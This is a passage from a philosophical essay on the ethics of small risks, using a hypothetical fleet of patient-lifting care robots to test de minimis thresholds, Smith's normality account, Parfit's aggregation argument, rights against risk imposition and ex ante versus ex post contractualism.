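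Smith raises a related difficulty himself. After an earthquake, a building's roof rests on 20 supports that can only just bear its weight, so it will collapse if any one fails. Engineers have checked each support carefully, and its failure would be both improbable and abnormal. If each support independently had a 1% chance of failing, the roof would have an 18% chance of collapsing. Abnormality doesn't accumulate in this way. The failure of at least one support is only as abnormal as the least abnormal single failure, so on this view someone thinking of moving in could ignore the risk of collapse.

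The lifting robots are like a roof with 5 million supports. If a patient can die only when a part breaks, then "at least one patient dies this year" is just as abnormal as the death of one particular patient, even though its probability is 63%. On this view, the manufacturer could plan as if nobody would die, although the chance that nobody dies over ten years is about one in 22,000.

Smith leaves the problem open. One could move the threshold so that the collapse counts, but he admits that this looks ad hoc without an independent reason. Lundgren and Stefánsson add that a threshold people can move to suit each case is little help to a risk analyst. Ignoring only outcomes that are both abnormal and improbable does not work either, since one can divide the collapse into outcomes that are each improbable enough to ignore.

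A better fix might be to cap the combined probability of everything a person ignores. The manufacturer could then ignore abnormal deaths only if all of them together were improbable, and dividing them more finely would not change the total. But the manufacturer could get around the cap by deciding about its robots one at a time. The total for each decision would then be one in 5 million a year, and it could again ignore every death. The cap needs a further rule that manufacturers must consider their fleets as a whole, and the idea of abnormality does not provide that rule.

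A defender of this view might reply that a year without deaths is normal, though unlikely. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, report that Smith reasons similarly about an author who has good evidence for every claim in a book but also strong statistical evidence that the book contains a mistake. On Smith's view, the author is not justified in believing that the book contains a mistake, because any particular mistake would need an explanation and a book without mistakes would not. Even if this is right about belief, it is a bad basis for managing a fleet, because a manufacturer that reasoned this way could set aside no money for victims' families even though it will almost certainly owe some.

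Others have suggested that having no errors at all can be abnormal. Littlejohn and Dutant recall a newspaper headline about a football team that "expects no surprises this season", which was news because seasons usually bring some surprises. *The Normality of Error* bases a theory of justified belief on the idea that it is sometimes more normal for appearances and reality to differ than to match. By analogy, ten years without a death in the fleet would be abnormal.

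Under Smith's three rules, however, at least one of "somebody dies" and "nobody dies" must have an abnormality of 0, because one of them must be true. If "nobody dies" is abnormal, then "somebody dies" has an abnormality of 0, and by the third rule so does the death of at least one particular patient. Since the patients are alike, the same is true of all of them, and none may ignore a risk of one in 500,000 over ten years. So the manufacturer cannot be obliged to consider the deaths if each patient may ignore their own. Yet a manufacturer has to take into account the difference between one patient's risk and the fleet's risk.

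The ranking also changes oddly with new information. Suppose a supplier reports that one of the 5 million pins is cracked but cannot say which, and the manufacturer takes the report as settled. "This robot has the cracked pin" then needs no explanation beyond what the report already requires. The subtraction therefore gives 0 for every robot, as it does for lottery tickets, and everyone must count the risk. A statistical forecast that one pin in 5 million will crack would not have this effect, although it gives each patient the same reason to worry. Littlejohn and Dutant describe a similar case about belief, in which someone reads a long series of clear letters for an eye doctor and then learns that one answer was wrong. If every answer was equally likely to be the mistake, the person seems to lose the justification for all of them, a result Littlejohn and Dutant consider too sceptical.

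### Cheap remedies and severe harms

Lundgren and Stefánsson object that, under any version of the de minimis principle, someone who ignores a risk may choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Smith replies that one could accept this or use ordinary expected utility to break ties. If two pins cost the same and one is less likely to crack, the tie-break favours the safer pin. But if the safer pin costs a cent more, the options are no longer tied, so the tie-break doesn't apply.

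The remaining objection is that people should not ignore risks they can remove cheaply. Lundgren and Stefánsson give the example of Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, two abnormal disorders that can kill if untreated but have fairly cheap treatments. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once a patient has symptoms, the absence of the disease would need explaining, so the doctor may no longer be entitled to ignore that possibility. For a disease with no clear symptoms at first, such as tick-borne Lyme disease, Smith imagines booking a trip abroad with no fever, rash or known tick bite. He thinks a traveller in that position may ignore the possibility of having early Lyme disease.

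Smith is probably right about the traveller, who only has to decide whether to book a trip. But someone writing a maintenance schedule for the robots has to decide whether to check for latent faults. A latent fault has given no sign, so a crack in any particular pin would be abnormal on the available evidence. Smith's rule would therefore let the manufacturer ignore cracks when deciding whether to order a five-minute inspection, even though the purpose of the inspection is to find cracks that have given no sign. Lundgren and Stefánsson have the stronger argument here.

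Their third objection is that the worst outcomes are sometimes the most abnormal. Building materials can release radon, and an extreme level is more dangerous than a moderate one but also more abnormal, so it seems easier to ignore. Smith answers that this depends on what people know. If they know only that materials release little radon on average, a high level in one batch needs no special explanation. If they have tested the batch thoroughly and found nothing, a high level does need one, and they may be able to ignore the possibility. He accepts that his rule will sometimes let people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and thinks this is correct in cases like that of the shopper whose drive might set off a nuclear war.

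A failure rate of one in ten billion per hour is an average, so it does not by itself entitle the manufacturer to ignore possible failures of its robots, though test results in a particular robot's inspection records might.

However, Smith's two examples are hard to reconcile. The traveller may ignore Lyme disease without being tested for it, but the builder is not permitted to ignore radon without testing the concrete. Perhaps the difference is that catching Lyme disease takes an event, a tick bite, whereas concrete simply varies. An uninspected pin could resemble either case, since it may have cracked because somebody dropped the robot or because steel varies from one batch to another.

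### Whether a learned controller's errors are abnormal

Smith's account fits broken pins and failed brakes because they interrupt a normal course of events, but an error by a learned controller may not interrupt anything. Nobody seems to have argued in print about whether such an error needs a special explanation in his sense. The closest work is by Schmidt and Sesing-Wagenpfeil, who apply Smith's related notion of normic support to software in the courtroom. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, it would take something abnormal for the claim to be false. They raise problems for software that predicts reoffending from bare statistics, but argue that DNA-matching software may sometimes provide evidence about an individual defendant. They address what a program's output can prove in court and leave open which failures its makers may ignore.

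There is a good case for treating a controller's errors as ordinary outcomes. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, explains that a learning algorithm adjusts its parameters until it performs well enough, and that such algorithms are never 100% accurate. Engineers stop training while some errors remain. When the controller later misjudges a grip, no part has broken, and the same parameters that produced millions of good lifts have produced a bad one. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call misclassification and statistical error "features" of machine learning as readily as "bugs". If they are right, the bad lift, like the marked ticket, has an abnormality of 0, and the manufacturer may not ignore it, however improbable it is.

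On the other hand, people do expect explanations when machines behave strangely. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) argues that if an autonomous vehicle suddenly veers off an empty road, we can reasonably infer from that single observation that an error occurred. Grindrod argues that people can be justified in believing a learned algorithm's output, such as a Google Maps report of a traffic jam. On Smith's account, such a belief is justified only if a false report would need special explanation. Anyone who accepts both Grindrod's claim and Smith's account must regard at least some of these errors as abnormal. Grindrod does not have to, because he relies on other standards of justification, including reliability.

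An error is abnormal if it needs more explanation than a success would have needed. Having an explanation is not enough, since a physicist could in principle explain why the marked ticket came up from the way the barrel spun. The injury to Tom, the care-home resident, does need more explanation, because his unusual way of expressing himself coincided with the noise of a lawnmower. But a robot might also pull too hard on a quiet morning after an ordinary request, and its engineers might be able to say only that the controller's millions of parameters happened to give the wrong answer for those sensor readings. They would explain a good lift in the same way, so this error looks like a losing ticket, while Tom's injury is closer to a brake failure.

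Before the robots go into use, the manufacturer cannot know which kind of error will occur. A million test lifts without an injury would resemble the thorough testing that Smith says can make a failure abnormal. But people who test a batch of concrete examine the material that will go into the house, while people who test a controller examine other lifts, and the next patient may move or speak in a way that none of those lifts included. A good test score is therefore more like knowing the average radon level. If so, it does not entitle the manufacturer to ignore the remaining errors, even on a view that would let it ignore broken pins.

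*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* warns that presenting statistical errors as inevitable can make it harder to blame anyone for the harm they cause. On the normic view, this familiar excuse counts against the manufacturer. A manufacturer that calls an error an ordinary result of how its robots work is admitting that it had to consider the error in advance.

The manufacturer could make the fatal outcome more abnormal, for example by adding a mechanical limiter to stop the robot's arm before it can press hard enough to kill. A misjudged grip would then be fatal only if the limiter also broke, which would need a special explanation. That might entitle a single patient to ignore the danger. But in a fleet of 5 million robots, some limiters will probably break, so the manufacturer again faces the problem of the roof.

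## The view that every chance of failure counts

Some philosophers reject all cut-offs, whether based on probability or on abnormality. They hold that a possible harm counts in proportion to its probability, however low. A one in 5 million chance of killing a patient counts for one 5-millionth as much as killing that patient for certain. That is very little for a single patient, but across 5 million patients it adds up to as much as one certain death. The manufacturer therefore has as much reason to prevent the fatal fault as it would have to prevent one death a year that it knew was coming.

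Someone might agree that an unlikely death always counts for something but deny that it counts in proportion to its probability. They might, for example, give very unlikely deaths only a tenth of their proportional weight. Defenders of the view need an argument against this as well as one against ignoring unlikely deaths.

### Parfit's nuclear engineers

Parfit's *Correspondence* (1981), a two-page letter to *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, replied to essays by Frank Miller and Rolf Sartorius and by Allen Buchanan. These writers had claimed that an act utilitarian, who tries to do whatever has the greatest expected benefit, should ignore tiny chances. Such a person would then have no reason to vote, because one vote almost never decides an election.

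Parfit answered with a calculation. On one estimate, a voter in an American presidential election had a one in 100 million chance of deciding the result, and there were 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is

(average benefit per American × 200 million) ÷ 100 million − the costs of voting

Voting is therefore worthwhile if the better candidate would bring the average American a benefit greater than half the burden of voting. If voting takes an hour, that benefit has to be worth only a little over half an hour. The large number of people who would benefit roughly offsets the small chance that one vote decides the election.

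Parfit conceded that a person might be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million risk to a single life. But he thought most people would want a nuclear engineer to consider the same chance of killing a million people.

A failing lifting robot kills only one patient, so this example does not settle what its manufacturer should do. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) adds a closer case. In it, each of many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, and the designers ignore chances that small. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, they would run the risk a million times in ten days. Parfit concludes that people should not ignore a small chance if it may affect very many people or if they will take it very many times. The robots work for 10 billion hours a year, so each year their manufacturer runs a one-in-ten-billion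 risk 10 billion times.

He also says that people can usually ignore a very small chance, which sounds like the de minimis principle. But he insists that it is still a chance, and that it should be counted at its actual size when the numbers are large. The concession makes most sense as permission to skip a calculation when the result is obvious. If a patient wants to get out of bed, and the robot has a one in ten billion chance of killing them in the next hour, counting that chance would hardly ever change the decision.

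A care home with 200 robots is a harder case. Its robots run for 400,000 hours a year, far too few to make a death likely. If every home has 200 robots, there are 25,000 homes, and each could claim to be in the ordinary situation where people can ignore small chances. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette 1987) suggests a way to answer them, in a discussion of Parfit's related argument about effects too small to notice. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette accepts his conclusion but objects to explaining that an act is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, since someone can evade that explanation by claiming that the other acts have not happened or probably won't. She prefers to ask how much an act increases somebody's risk. On that approach, a home adds 0.00004 expected deaths a year whatever the other 24,999 homes do.

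### Thresholds, zero risk and weighing

In *Technological risk and small probabilities*, Shrader-Frechette (1985) distinguishes three positions on what society should do about small risks. The probability-threshold position is that society should ignore any risk that gives the average person less than a one in a million chance of death per year. She says this position underlies most public policy on acceptable risk, especially in the United States. The zero-risk position is that society should accept no risk. The weighted-risk position is that a risk can be more or less acceptable depending on factors besides its probability.

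She examines three arguments for a threshold: the economist Kenneth Arrow's from decision theory, Comar and Gibson's about what is real, and Starr and Whipple's about what people can know. She argues that their most common mistake is the unstated assumption that a risk's probability alone shows whether it is acceptable. She suggests weighing risks, costs and benefits by ethical criteria instead of relying on mathematics alone.

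The book chapter *Risk Evaluation and the Probability-Threshold Position* (Shrader-Frechette 1985) shows how little the size of a probability can reveal about a risk. An official American study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. For 150 reactors running for 30 years, that means about a 1 in 4 chance of at least one core melt. Neither figure is wrong, but people who set a threshold between them would ignore the risk if they used the first figure and count it if they used the second.

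Shrader-Frechette calls an earlier proposal by Okrent and Whipple much more defensible because it seems to consider why people might accept a risk. They would have accepted an annual risk of death of up to one in 10,000 for essential technologies, one in 100,000 for beneficial ones and one in a million for peripheral ones. The proposal still leaves out how many people are exposed, so if the fleet doubled, the number of deaths allowed would double too.

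Small risks to one person can also add up. *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette 1991) calls this the "contributors dilemma", in which people face many hazards that experts declare acceptable one at a time, though the total is clearly unacceptable. Suppose a patient encounters 1,000 devices, drugs and cleaning products, each with a fatal risk just below one in a million a year. Together they give the patient almost a one in 1,000 chance of dying each year, yet each manufacturer could call its own contribution negligible. Regulators can limit the total instead, but according to a text from the National Academies, they then have to decide what to add up, such as everything one factory releases or only what reaches people through drinking water.

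Shrader-Frechette does not conclude that governments should forbid every small risk. Regulating them all would be extraordinarily difficult and expensive, and no society can reach zero risk. Risks therefore have to be weighed, though not necessarily by expected deaths alone. She reports that some risk assessors count n deaths in a single catastrophe as n² deaths, because a catastrophe disrupts society, but she does not commit herself to the formula. In the case of the lifting robots, a software update with a one in 5 million chance of killing all 5 million patients carries one expected death, the same as the independent failures. Squaring the number of deaths raises the update's figure to 5 million and leaves the other at about one. Much like someone who hands a wallet to Pascal's mugger, a manufacturer that used this formula would devote nearly all its safety work to one very unlikely event.

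### One care home or the whole population

A defender of thresholds could let the threshold depend on how many people are exposed. Lundgren and Stefánsson think any sensible version of the de minimis principle must do this, but argue that doing so leads to a dilemma. Suppose people may ignore a risk of 10⁻ⁿ or less if it falls on no more than m people. Someone deciding for a whole population larger than m must not ignore the risk, but if the same population is divided into groups of m or fewer, someone deciding for any one group may ignore it.

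In the robot case, suppose a decision-maker may ignore an annual risk of death below one in a million if it falls on no more than 1,000 people. Each care home has 200 patients, and each patient's annual risk is one in 5 million, so all 25,000 homes may ignore the fatal fault. Yet the chance that it kills somebody is 63% in one year and over 99.99% in ten. Every home has followed the rule, and nobody had to consider a death that was nearly certain. Lundgren and Stefánsson say this defeats the purpose of the principle, which is to let people disregard risks that almost certainly won't make a difference.

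The alternative is to apply the principle to the whole population over time. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no real decision-maker could do that. A regulator assessing a new chemical would have to predict its long-run effects and account for other chemicals that companies may introduce later. Even a perfectly rational regulator might fail, because the future may not yet be determined. The dilemma also weakens what Adler considers the most promising argument for thresholds, that they save effort, because a threshold that requires surveying everything saves none. If decision-makers may choose which group to consider, the same risk can be both negligible and not negligible.

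The manufacturer might reply that its fleet is an obvious place to stop adding up risks. A company can easily multiply one in ten billion by 10 billion hours, so when it decides about a single fault, it can get much closer to the global calculation than Lundgren and Stefánsson suggest. However, the fleet is only one of many groups over which risks could be added up. Suppose the law let manufacturers ignore any fault that would kill fewer than one person in a hundred years across a whole fleet. A thousand faults just below that limit, spread over all the machines in hospitals, would kill nearly ten people a year.

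Anyone who weighs risks in proportion to their probability avoids the dilemma. Each of the 25,000 care homes counts 0.00004 expected deaths, and these add up to the one expected death that the manufacturer counts. The total is the same whether or not the failures are independent, because expected values add either way. The manufacturer and the homes may still reach different decisions because they have different remedies available, but they will agree on how much the risk matters.

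The best reason to weigh small risks in proportion to their size, instead of merely giving them some weight, is that their total weight should not depend on how decisions are grouped. Suppose risks below one in a million count for a tenth of their size, and six years of being lifted by a machine give a care home patient a 1.2 in a million chance of being killed. If the home decides one year at a time, each year's risk is below the threshold, and the six together count as 0.12 in a million. If it makes one decision for all six years, the risk counts in full, at 1.2 in a million. The patient faces the same danger either way, so the tenfold difference is hard to justify.

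### Paint for a playground

Lundgren and Stefánsson have another argument, which applies only to rules that leave small risks out completely. They compare two options in three possible states of the world, using higher numbers for better outcomes:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Option A is at least as good as option B whatever happens, and better in state 3, so decision theorists say that it "state-wise dominates" option B. The two options look equally good if state 3 is improbable enough to ignore, but Lundgren and Stefánsson hold that no good rule for handling risk should treat them as equal.

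Supporters of this view use an example to answer the objection that real options never differ only in an improbable outcome. A risk analyst has to rank two paints for a playground by their health risks alone. One contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition, and the other does not. An analyst who ignored the possibility that a child with the condition would play there would have to report that the two paints were equally safe.

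This example depends heavily on the narrow instructions. A committee choosing the paint would also care about price and how long it lasts, and the safer paint might do worse on both. There is still something wrong with giving the risk no weight, because the analyst's report would be false. Smith's tie-break would rank the safer paint higher, but only by letting a risk he had set aside affect the ranking.

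Dominance does not show how much weight the risk should have, because an analyst who gave it a hundredth of its proportional weight would also choose the safer paint. The case for proportional weighting must therefore depend on how risks add up.

Views that count every chance can also conflict with dominance. Beckstead and Thomas argue that theories on which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can outweigh anything else violate some very plausible dominance principles. Such theories, they add, rank an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite payoff above any certain finite payoff. Lundgren and Stefánsson set aside problems about infinite sequences, which they consider of little practical relevance. That seems reasonable for the robots, which can kill at most 5 million people, but their case against thresholds therefore does not establish that expected value is right in every decision.

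### Thresholds as practical tools

In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) respond from the point of view of risk analysis. They point out that arguments about the principle have relied largely on probabilities, and they also consider uncertainty-based approaches to risk. They defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice".

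Attention to uncertainty suggests a stricter rule, under which people may ignore a risk only if its probability is low and they have good enough evidence for that probability, a condition called a knowledge threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson use two coins in their original article to show why evidence might matter. Suppose someone has excellent evidence that one coin is fair, but knows only that the other has either two heads or two tails. They may give each coin a 50% probability of landing heads, but they should be much more confident in the estimate for the fair coin. Similarly, a manufacturer that has watched its fleet for twenty years knows more about the failure rate than one that has only a computer model, even if both estimate it at one in ten billion.

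Lundgren and Stefánsson reply in the same article that the dilemma returns at every level of certainty for which the rule sets a threshold. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022), a short response to Aven and Seif, clarifies the argument that the principle has problems whether people apply it locally or globally.

Their reply holds for the robots. If the manufacturer knows the failure rate very well, all the care homes meet the knowledge condition and may ignore the fault. But the better the manufacturer knows the rate, the surer it can be that about one patient a year will die. A knowledge threshold is worth having because it protects patients against badly mistaken estimates, but it does not protect them against accurately estimated risks that add up across the care homes.

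Aven and Seif still have a point about practice. Lundgren and Stefánsson say they are criticising a theory of how people should choose, not examining how risk analysts work. They also mention Mumpower's observation that a threshold could sometimes lead to the same decision as a full comparison of costs and benefits. This could happen if very small risks cost much more to eliminate than larger ones.

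An engineer with 3,000 possible faults to investigate could reasonably use a threshold to decide which ones to study first. The faults below it should stay on the list, and someone should add up their expected deaths from time to time, so that the manufacturer can still discover if several hundred minor faults are together worse than the one it has been studying.

### Why counting a risk does not mean removing it

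A manufacturer may give a death from the fault its full weight and still decide to leave the fault in place. Suppose lifting by hand would cause ten fatal falls a year among the same patients, and the robots prevent all of them. Withdrawing the robots would save one patient, but ten others would die, so the manufacturer should keep the robots in use.

Reducing one risk can also increase another. In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette describes how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration required guard rails around meat-cutting machinery to protect workers. Officials then realised that the rails were unsanitary and increased consumers' risk from infected meat. She adds that money spent on reducing one danger cannot be spent on reducing others.

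The robots' manufacturer could make a similar mistake. Suppose a mechanical limiter on the arm would cut crushing deaths from 1 a year to 0.1, but would sometimes jam mid-lift and drop the patient. If the chance of a fatal drop is 1.5 in ten billion per hour, the limiter causes 1.5 deaths a year, and the total rises from 1 to 1.6. The manufacturer should leave the limiter out, but it could discover this only by counting two probabilities far below the usual thresholds. Counting every chance can therefore give a reason to reject a safety measure as well as to adopt one.

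If every chance of failure counts, the manufacturer has some duties even when the risk remains. It has to look for remedies, use those whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and reconsider when circumstances change. If a supplier develops a limiter that never jams, a manufacturer that had accepted the deaths in order to prevent falls would have a reason to fit it, while one that had dismissed the fault as negligible would have no reason to look for a better limiter.

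The expected number of deaths does not reflect how risk is shared among patients. Shrader-Frechette objects to thresholds based on an average person because children, elderly people and people with allergies may face much more than the average risk. Suppose that half of the robots' victims come from a group of 50,000 patients with brittle bones. Each of them has a one in 100,000 chance of being killed in a year, although the average across all the fleet's patients is still one in 5 million. The expected number of deaths is the same as if the risk were spread evenly, so a manufacturer that considered only that number would have no reason to prefer an even spread. Patients with brittle bones could reasonably ask why they should bear so much more risk than everyone else.

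## The view that risk must be justified to each person exposed

Many philosophers think that anyone who imposes a risk owes a justification to each person exposed to it, however good the overall outcome looks. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which makes 40 expected deaths. An even policy would halve everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. An uneven policy would lower the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The uneven policy saves more lives, but those million people could object that it makes them five times as likely to die for the sake of others.

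The lifting robots could have the same effect on the 50,000 patients with brittle bones if those patients bear half of the fleet's risk. Suppose that hand lifts, which cause ten fatal falls a year, are as dangerous for these patients as for everyone else. Switching to robots then results in nine fewer deaths a year overall, but leaves these patients worse off because their risk rises from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100,000.

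In this case the care homes could easily go on lifting those patients by hand. That would reduce the total to 0.6 deaths, so someone who cared only about totals would recommend it too. The two views conflict when the homes can't do this, for instance because they can't keep enough nurses on duty for so few patients.

### A right against every risk

One way to protect individuals is to give each of them a right not to be put at risk. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, accepts that people have a claim that others not cause them harm. On its own, this claim does not cover reckless acts that turn out harmless. In one of her examples, someone plays Russian roulette on a victim who never finds out, and the gun doesn't fire. A right against risk would explain why the player acted wrongly despite causing no harm.

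But almost everything people do imposes some risk. Thomson imagines a landowner who throws a log onto a highway. A man who walks there every morning might trip over it. So might a man who is in Hong Kong that day, since he could change his plans and fly in. If people have a right against every risk, the landowner has infringed the rights of everyone who could have got there. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, because a right against every risk would forbid ordinary life.

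Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions to this problem. One is a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, and the other is a right that people may sometimes infringe if they compensate for the infringement.

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) explains why it is hard to justify a threshold below which a risk violates no one's rights, where the size of a risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. In the natural-rights tradition, in which Nozick works, stealing a single penny violates the owner's rights. At Adler's price for a life, each patient's yearly risk from the robot is worth 120 pennies. Since the tradition sets no minimum for harms that are certain to occur, it has no obvious basis for setting one for risks.

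A threshold also gives people a reason to spread risk over more people. In an example that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would face a one in a thousand chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river, where a million people would each face a one in a million chance. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights, although dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody. Under the same threshold, none of the robots' patients would have a complaint. The threshold would also permit Russian roulette with one loaded revolver hidden among enough empty ones, which is another case of Smith's lottery problem.

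McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, retains a right against every risk but denies, as Smith explains, that infringing a right is always wrong. Someone who will die without a drug may take it from another person's stockpile, even though the owner has a right to it. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer may infringe 5 million rights if its reasons are good enough. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, since wanting a slice of toast would be reason enough. The objection is weaker in the case of the robots, because getting a frail person safely out of bed is a much better reason than wanting toast. Smith would rather rethink the idea of risk, separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A right that depended on abnormality would face the same difficulty with a large fleet as his earlier proposal did.

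McKerlie is more pessimistic in *Rights and Risk* (1986). He thinks Nozick's argument can be answered, but that a moral view based on rights is by its nature unable to handle risk satisfactorily. Thomson does not appeal to a right in the roulette case. She says the act was wrong because it imposed a high risk of harm and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible.

Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that people have a right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. This view does not prohibit all risky activity, but the manufacturer still needs to know which reasons are sufficient.

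### An equitable system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from a prima facie right against being exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. It can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A small risk can therefore be unjustified even when a larger one is justified.

In ordinary traffic, drivers endanger each other, but each of them also gets to drive. Simpson and Müller describe a world based on *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars, and Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The animals on foot bear a new risk and get nothing in return, so even a small risk to them would fail Hansson's test.

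Most of the robots' patients are in the same position as the drivers, because their risk of dying while being lifted falls from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5 million a year. The patients with brittle bones face extra danger, so they are not in that position unless the homes offer them something that makes up for it.

It is less clear whether visitors benefit from the robots. So far a failing robot has endangered only the patient it is lifting. Suppose its arm can also swing out and kill someone standing beside the bed, again with a chance of one in ten billion per hour. A daughter who spends 50 hours a year within reach of a working robot has a 1 in 200 million chance of being killed that year, though the robot does not lift her. Whether she benefits depends on which machines count as part of the system. If only the robots count, she resembles a Mole. If every machine in society counts, she benefits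 from many risks that fall on other people, and may need a robot herself in thirty years. But if the system is wide enough, almost any hazard could pass the test, including one that always falls on the same people. Hansson's requirement that the system be equitable is meant to exclude such a hazard, so much of the argument about a particular machine will be about what "equitable" means.

Payment can also make a risk advantageous. Nozick considers prohibiting a risky action, permitting it if the agent compensates those harmed, and permitting it if the agent compensates everyone exposed. The last option would cost $1.20 a year for each patient and three cents for the daughter. Nozick points out that calculating and making such payments could be enormously expensive, and sending the daughter her payment would cost more than the payment itself. But paying only the victims' families would miss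 the half of the deaths that nobody traces to a robot, whereas a $1.20 discount on every patient's bill would reach all the patients before anyone died.

Nozick also discusses Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death in pursuit of their own ends. Nozick replies that children who die from these risks never get a comparable benefit. A similar problem arises for patients near the end of their lives, who have little time left to enjoy the wider system's benefits.

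### Judging the risk before and after a death

According to contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed, an action is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Contractualists compare individual people's complaints without adding them up, so minor inconveniences to a million people cannot outweigh one person's death. They disagree about when to make the comparison.

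Ex ante contractualists assess people's claims before the outcome of a policy is known. As *On Ex Ante Contractualism* explains, the strength of each person's claim then depends on the policy's expected value for that person. An ordinary patient has no complaint about the robots, because her risk of death would be ten times higher without them. Ex post contractualists look at how people actually fare under the policy. On this view, if a patient dies, the fact that her death was unlikely does not make her loss any smaller.

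On the ex post view, whether it is wrong to use the robots depends on what would replace them. If they only spared patients some discomfort, the dead patient's complaint would be far stronger than anybody else's, and the manufacturer would have to withdraw the robots. But if lifting patients by hand would cause ten fatal falls, ten other people would have equally strong complaints against withdrawing the robots. Comparing complaints one by one then gives a tie, and contractualists need some further principle to say that ten deaths are worse than one.

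The two views also treat the daughter differently. Before the event, she can complain of a 1 in 200 million risk, while a patient who lost the robot could complain of an extra risk of 1.8 in a million, which is 360 times greater. The ex ante view therefore allows the robots even though she gets nothing from them, whereas Hansson's criterion requires some benefit to her. Under the ex post view, a visitor who dies has as strong a complaint as any patient who dies from a fall. Both views would require a cheap precaution, such as a painted line on the floor that keeps visitors out of the robots' reach, because no patient would lose anything by it.

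Suikkanen argues in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the ex ante view gives moral weight to irrelevant information about people's identities. Suppose a database could identify the one patient whom a robot will kill this year, and that the only way to save her is to withdraw the whole fleet. Until someone checks the database, every patient's risk is 1 in 5 million, and the manufacturer can justify the robots to all of them. After that, one patient faces certain death, and her complaint outweighs any other patient's small risk of a fall. The manufacturer would have to withdraw the robots and expect ten other deaths, which gives it a strange reason not to check.

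*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes avoiding this by discounting complaints by objective risk, the actual risk, instead of epistemic risk, the risk judged from what people know. Looking in the database would then not change anyone's complaint. A patient whose robot has a cracked pin that is bound to break would have a nearly full-strength complaint even if nobody had noticed the crack. This proposal is hard to apply in practice because a manufacturer deciding whether to sell the robots could not tell how strong its patients' complaints were.

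The ex post view has the opposite problem with probability. Suppose engineers make the fatal fault a thousand times rarer, so that the fleet kills one patient every thousand years on average. If that patient's complaint keeps its full strength, the improvement does nothing to justify the robots. A defender could discount the complaint by the chance that at least one patient dies, which in the original fleet is 63% in a year. But over ten years that chance is more than 99.99%, so the strength of a complaint would depend on the period the manufacturer chose to consider, which was also a problem for thresholds.

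*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of routine, socially useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. If the manufacturer could justify the robot to a patient before the lift, and only that moment counts, her death gives her no new complaint. The manufacturer could promise compensation as part of the original policy, but a patient who would rather have $1.20 off her bill than $6 million for her heirs would have no reason to insist on it.

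Suikkanen's own proposal, "risk-acknowledging" ex post contractualism, counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This combination suits the robots because the manufacturer has two decisions to make. It knows only the patients' prospects when it decides whether to deploy the fleet, but by the time it decides what to do for a bereaved family, it knows that somebody has died. It would be odd to respond to the family by citing how unlikely the death was.

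### Whether a risk harms someone who escapes it

In an average year, all but one of the 5 million patients survive being lifted. Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing people to a risk harms them even if nothing comes of it, because the exposure itself lowers their welfare. Steigleder adapts one of her examples, in which an airline lets a full plane take off with technical defects that could make it crash in unfavourable circumstances. He agrees with Finkelstein that it makes sense to call each passenger's increased risk of death a harm.

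Thomson disagrees. She denies that a small chance of death is a harm just because people often prefer a certain bruise to it. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry gave a further reason, which Steigleder sets out. Suppose a toxin makes workers ill only if they have a certain physical characteristic, and 25% of those who breathe it do. A worker without the characteristic was never going to fall ill. The 25% figure describes the group and reflects ignorance about which members have the characteristic.

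Steigleder replies, following Peter Railton, that a toxin may also leave hidden changes in the workers' bodies that make a later illness easier to trigger, which would give them a real vulnerability they did not have before. This reply works for some toxins but not for the robots, because a safe lift leaves no such change. Treating risk as a harm would also count the same harm twice. If each patient's risk is a harm worth $1.20, the fleet does $6 million of harm each year through exposure and another $6 million when the expected death occurs. The patients together seem to have suffered only one death's worth of harm, so it is more plausible that safe lifts harm nobody.

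People can wrong someone without harming them. In Steigleder's example, Smith picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so Jones was never in danger, but Smith still violated his rights. According to Steigleder, whether an act violates someone's rights depends on what a reasonable person has to assume at the time.

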